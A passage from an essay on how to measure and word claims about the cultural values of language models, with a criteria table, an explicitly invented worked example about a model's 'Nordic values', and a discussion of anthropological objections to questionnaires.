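Khan and colleagues recommended registering the study design in advance. For a study of cultural values, the plan should specify the countries, the distance measure, any constants and the rules for dropping questions, since each of these can change which country appears closest to the model. Writing the plan takes a day or two. Researchers can still report surprises, as long as they label them and test them again on new answers.

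People from the culture described should help choose the questions and interpret the answers. Dev and colleagues warn that without diverse raters, a model may seem fluent only because it meets the expectations of a dominant culture. Paying participants need not cost much. The study that MBZUAI describes paid 80 people from 16 regions £9 an hour, so an hour from each would have cost £720. Finding suitable people and checking their work takes more effort. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses hidden attention checks and pairs of oppositely worded questions to catch careless answers.

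Study participants and experts can both introduce stereotypes. Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *Daisy*, criticise an earlier Danish benchmark for which 63 participants wrote the prompts. One prompt was "What are Danish families like?", which is hard to answer without a stereotype. Dev and colleagues list avoiding stereotypes as one of their goals, but their example of a good answer about disagreeing with a boss recommends directness for the Dutch and indirectness for the Japanese, though they want the model to ask for context first. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* rejects topics that do not reveal cultural differences, and a test made only of topics that do reveal them will make cultures look further apart than they are.

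The table shows which error each criterion guards against, which claims need it, and where it comes from.

| Criterion | Error | Claims that need it | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Projection | All | Wallach and colleagues and Bean and colleagues on definitions; the five claims are new here |
| Name the conditions | Sampling | All | Didenko and colleagues, extended here |
| Report spread and refusals | Sampling | All | Nguyen and Ahmad on spread; refusals added here |
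| Compare whole distributions | Stereotyping | Closeness, imitation | Bean and colleagues on human ratings, adapted here |
| Include dummy respondents | Projection | Closeness, imitation | Proposed here |
| Test equivalence | Projection | Possession, and any claim that names a trait | Survey research |
| Compare with variation within countries | Stereotyping | Closeness, imitation | Proposed here |
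| Check behaviour | Projection | Possession, treatment | Wallach and colleagues |
| Compare training | Attribution to an origin | Origin | Cronbach and Meehl on experiments, adapted here |
| Fix the analysis in advance | Projection | All | Khan and colleagues |
| Involve people from the culture | Stereotyping, projection | Imitation, treatment, and any description of a culture | Dev and colleagues |

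### "Model X has Nordic values"

Suppose a team asks Model X the ten questions behind the cultural map, once each, in English, and tells it to answer as "an average human being". The answers place Model X nearest to Denmark, then Sweden, and the team concludes that it has Nordic values. Another team repeats the study using the criteria. The model, the studies and all the numbers below are invented.

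The team decides to test a claim about closeness and defines "Nordic" as the average of Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden. It registers its plan and chooses the Netherlands as a comparison, because Dutch people give similar answers but are not Nordic. It then tests version 4.1 of the model with many wordings in three languages.

| Respondent | Distance from Nordic average | Distance from Dutch average | Refusals |
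|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, English, "average human being" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Model X, English, no persona | 0.7 | 0.6 | 18% |
| Model X, Danish, no persona | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15% |
| Model X, Arabic, no persona | 1.9 | 1.8 | 31% |
| Random answers | 2.6 | 2.5 | none |
| Midpoint answers | 2.2 | 2.1 | none |

Rewording the questions typically changes the distance between the model's answers and a country's by 0.3, so a difference of 0.1 is too small for the team to call the model Nordic rather than Dutch. In English and Danish, the model is much closer to Nordic people than either dummy respondent is, but in Arabic it is hardly closer than one who always ticks the middle option.

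The team also places individual Nordic respondents on the map. About 80 per cent of them are further from the Nordic average than the model is in English without a persona, so a person who gave the model's answers would not stand out among them. Even in Arabic, about 20 per cent are further from the average than the model is.

An extra question about the importance of religion gives a less flattering result.

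| Answer | Nordic respondents | Model X | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important (1) | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Rather important (2) | 20% | 0% | 25% |
| Not very important (3) | 40% | 100% | 25% |
| Not at all important (4) | 30% | 0% | 25% |
| Average | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The model's average is 0.1 from the Nordic average, while the average of the random answers is 0.4 away. To compare the distributions, the team adds up the smaller of the two percentages for each answer. Model X overlaps with Nordic respondents by 40 per cent, and the random answers overlap with them by 10 + 20 + 25 + 25 = 80 per cent. On this question, the model resembles one fairly typical Nordic person rather than a Nordic population.

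The team then gives the ten questions to 60 models and finds that the answers do not group as they do across countries. It therefore treats a position on the map as a summary of ten answers, not as a measure of "self-expression". It also sends the model 300 requests for advice about family conflicts in English and 300 in Arabic. The model puts the user's wishes first 58 per cent of the time in English and 55 per cent in Arabic, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey had suggested a large difference, so it predicted the advice poorly.

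Finally, readers from Denmark and Finland object that the ten questions leave out much of what they consider Nordic, such as trust in the state. The team drops the phrase "Nordic values" and, having compared no training, offers no explanation of the result. It publishes this claim:

> When version 4.1 of Model X was asked ten survey questions in English or Danish, its average answers were about as close to those of Nordic people as to those of Dutch people. They were much closer to both than random or midpoint answers were. In Arabic, its answers were hardly closer than midpoint answers. Without a persona, it refused to answer 15 to 31 per cent of the questions, depending on the language. Differences between its survey answers in English and Arabic did not predict differences in its family advice.

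This is duller than the original headline but more useful to a company that plans to offer the model in Arabic. It still would not show that the model knows much about the Nordic countries. Nielsen and colleagues asked five real models 741 factual questions about Danish cultural heritage, and the best scored only 0.27 out of 1.

### Can a questionnaire capture culture at all?

Some anthropologists would reject even the cautious claim, because it still reduces culture to numbers. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz thought the study of culture should be "in search of meaning". He called for thick description, which explains what an action means to the people involved, while thin description records only what an observer can see. *Culture in the Code* (2026) retells his example of the Balinese cockfight. An observer who recorded only the bets might conclude that the gamblers were irrational.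 He would miss the connection between the fights and the standing of the men who take part, who are often the most respected in the community.

In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue that standardised numbers remove the context that gives human activity its meaning. This is a fair criticism of values surveys. Two women may both rate the importance of God in their lives as 10 out of 10, one because she fears punishment and the other because prayer comforted her when she was ill.

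The objection is strongest against anyone who treats survey scores as an account of what a culture is. It is much weaker against the claim about Model X, which concerns only whether two sets of answers match. Thick description of a model is also difficult because there is no community of models whose shared understandings an anthropologist could learn, but she can study the people who use them. For *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), researchers held workshops with 37 people in three South Asian countries to learn how they interpreted AI-generated images of their own cultures. Such workshops can reveal faults that no one thought to ask about in a questionnaire.

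But thick description does not prevent the errors of national character studies. Benedict's book on Japan gave plenty of context and interpretation, and her critics still thought she had mistaken the ideology of one class for the culture of a nation. Thirty-seven people cannot represent South Asia either. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge a risk of applying one culture's standard of meaning to another in a way that is harder to notice. They also propose that language models could help write thick descriptions on a large scale. That may be useful elsewhere, but it would be circular in a study of whose culture the models reflect.

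They regard thickness as a matter of degree and describe qualitative coding as a practical way to combine the two approaches. A researcher writes a detailed description of something to look for in a text, then scores each text for it, for example from 0 (not present) to 3 (highly present). Jordanian readers could explain how a considerate adviser in their community acknowledges what a daughter owes her parents, and trained coders could then score a chatbot's advice for that kind of acknowledgement. This order follows Benedict's argument that somebody has to understand a society before polling it.

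### Would criteria this strict stop useful work?

A small research group could reasonably object that it doesn't have the resources to do all this. Wallach and colleagues agree that their framework would take a lot of work, but say that any other improvement would too. Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist, and ask authors to explain any items they skip.

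Many tests for people might fail this standard, but that would be an odd reason for AI researchers to lower it. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. He concludes that psychologists should test their measures more rigorously, because even replicable results are uninformative without valid measures.

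The amount of work needed depends largely on the claim. Ten questions in 30 wordings and three languages, with ten runs of each, come to 9,000 short queries, fewer than half the number of responses in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. That is enough for a decent claim about closeness. The criteria that take more work apply only to claims that a model has a trait, got it from a particular source, or treats its users accordingly.

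But journals would have delayed some valuable work if they had demanded every criterion from the start. Tao and colleagues could not have tested equivalence on dozens of models in 2023, and later studies confirmed the Western lean they reported. Cronbach and Meehl accepted an unvalidated test as a source of suggestions, though not as a basis for final decisions. The criteria should therefore govern how authors word a claim and how others use it, more than whether a study is published.

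Many practical questions can be answered without a claim about a model's values. A company that wants to serve Jordanians can ask Jordanians to judge the model's advice. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (Saha, Pandey and Choudhury, 2025) argues that no list of tested cultures can be complete, because age, religion, region and other factors combine to form new cultures, and all cultures change. It proposes testing instead whether a model notices when a culture is unfamiliar, asks about it and learns quickly. A model that does this could be useful to a Jordanian whose views are far from the national average, regardless of which country's survey answers the model's own answers resemble.
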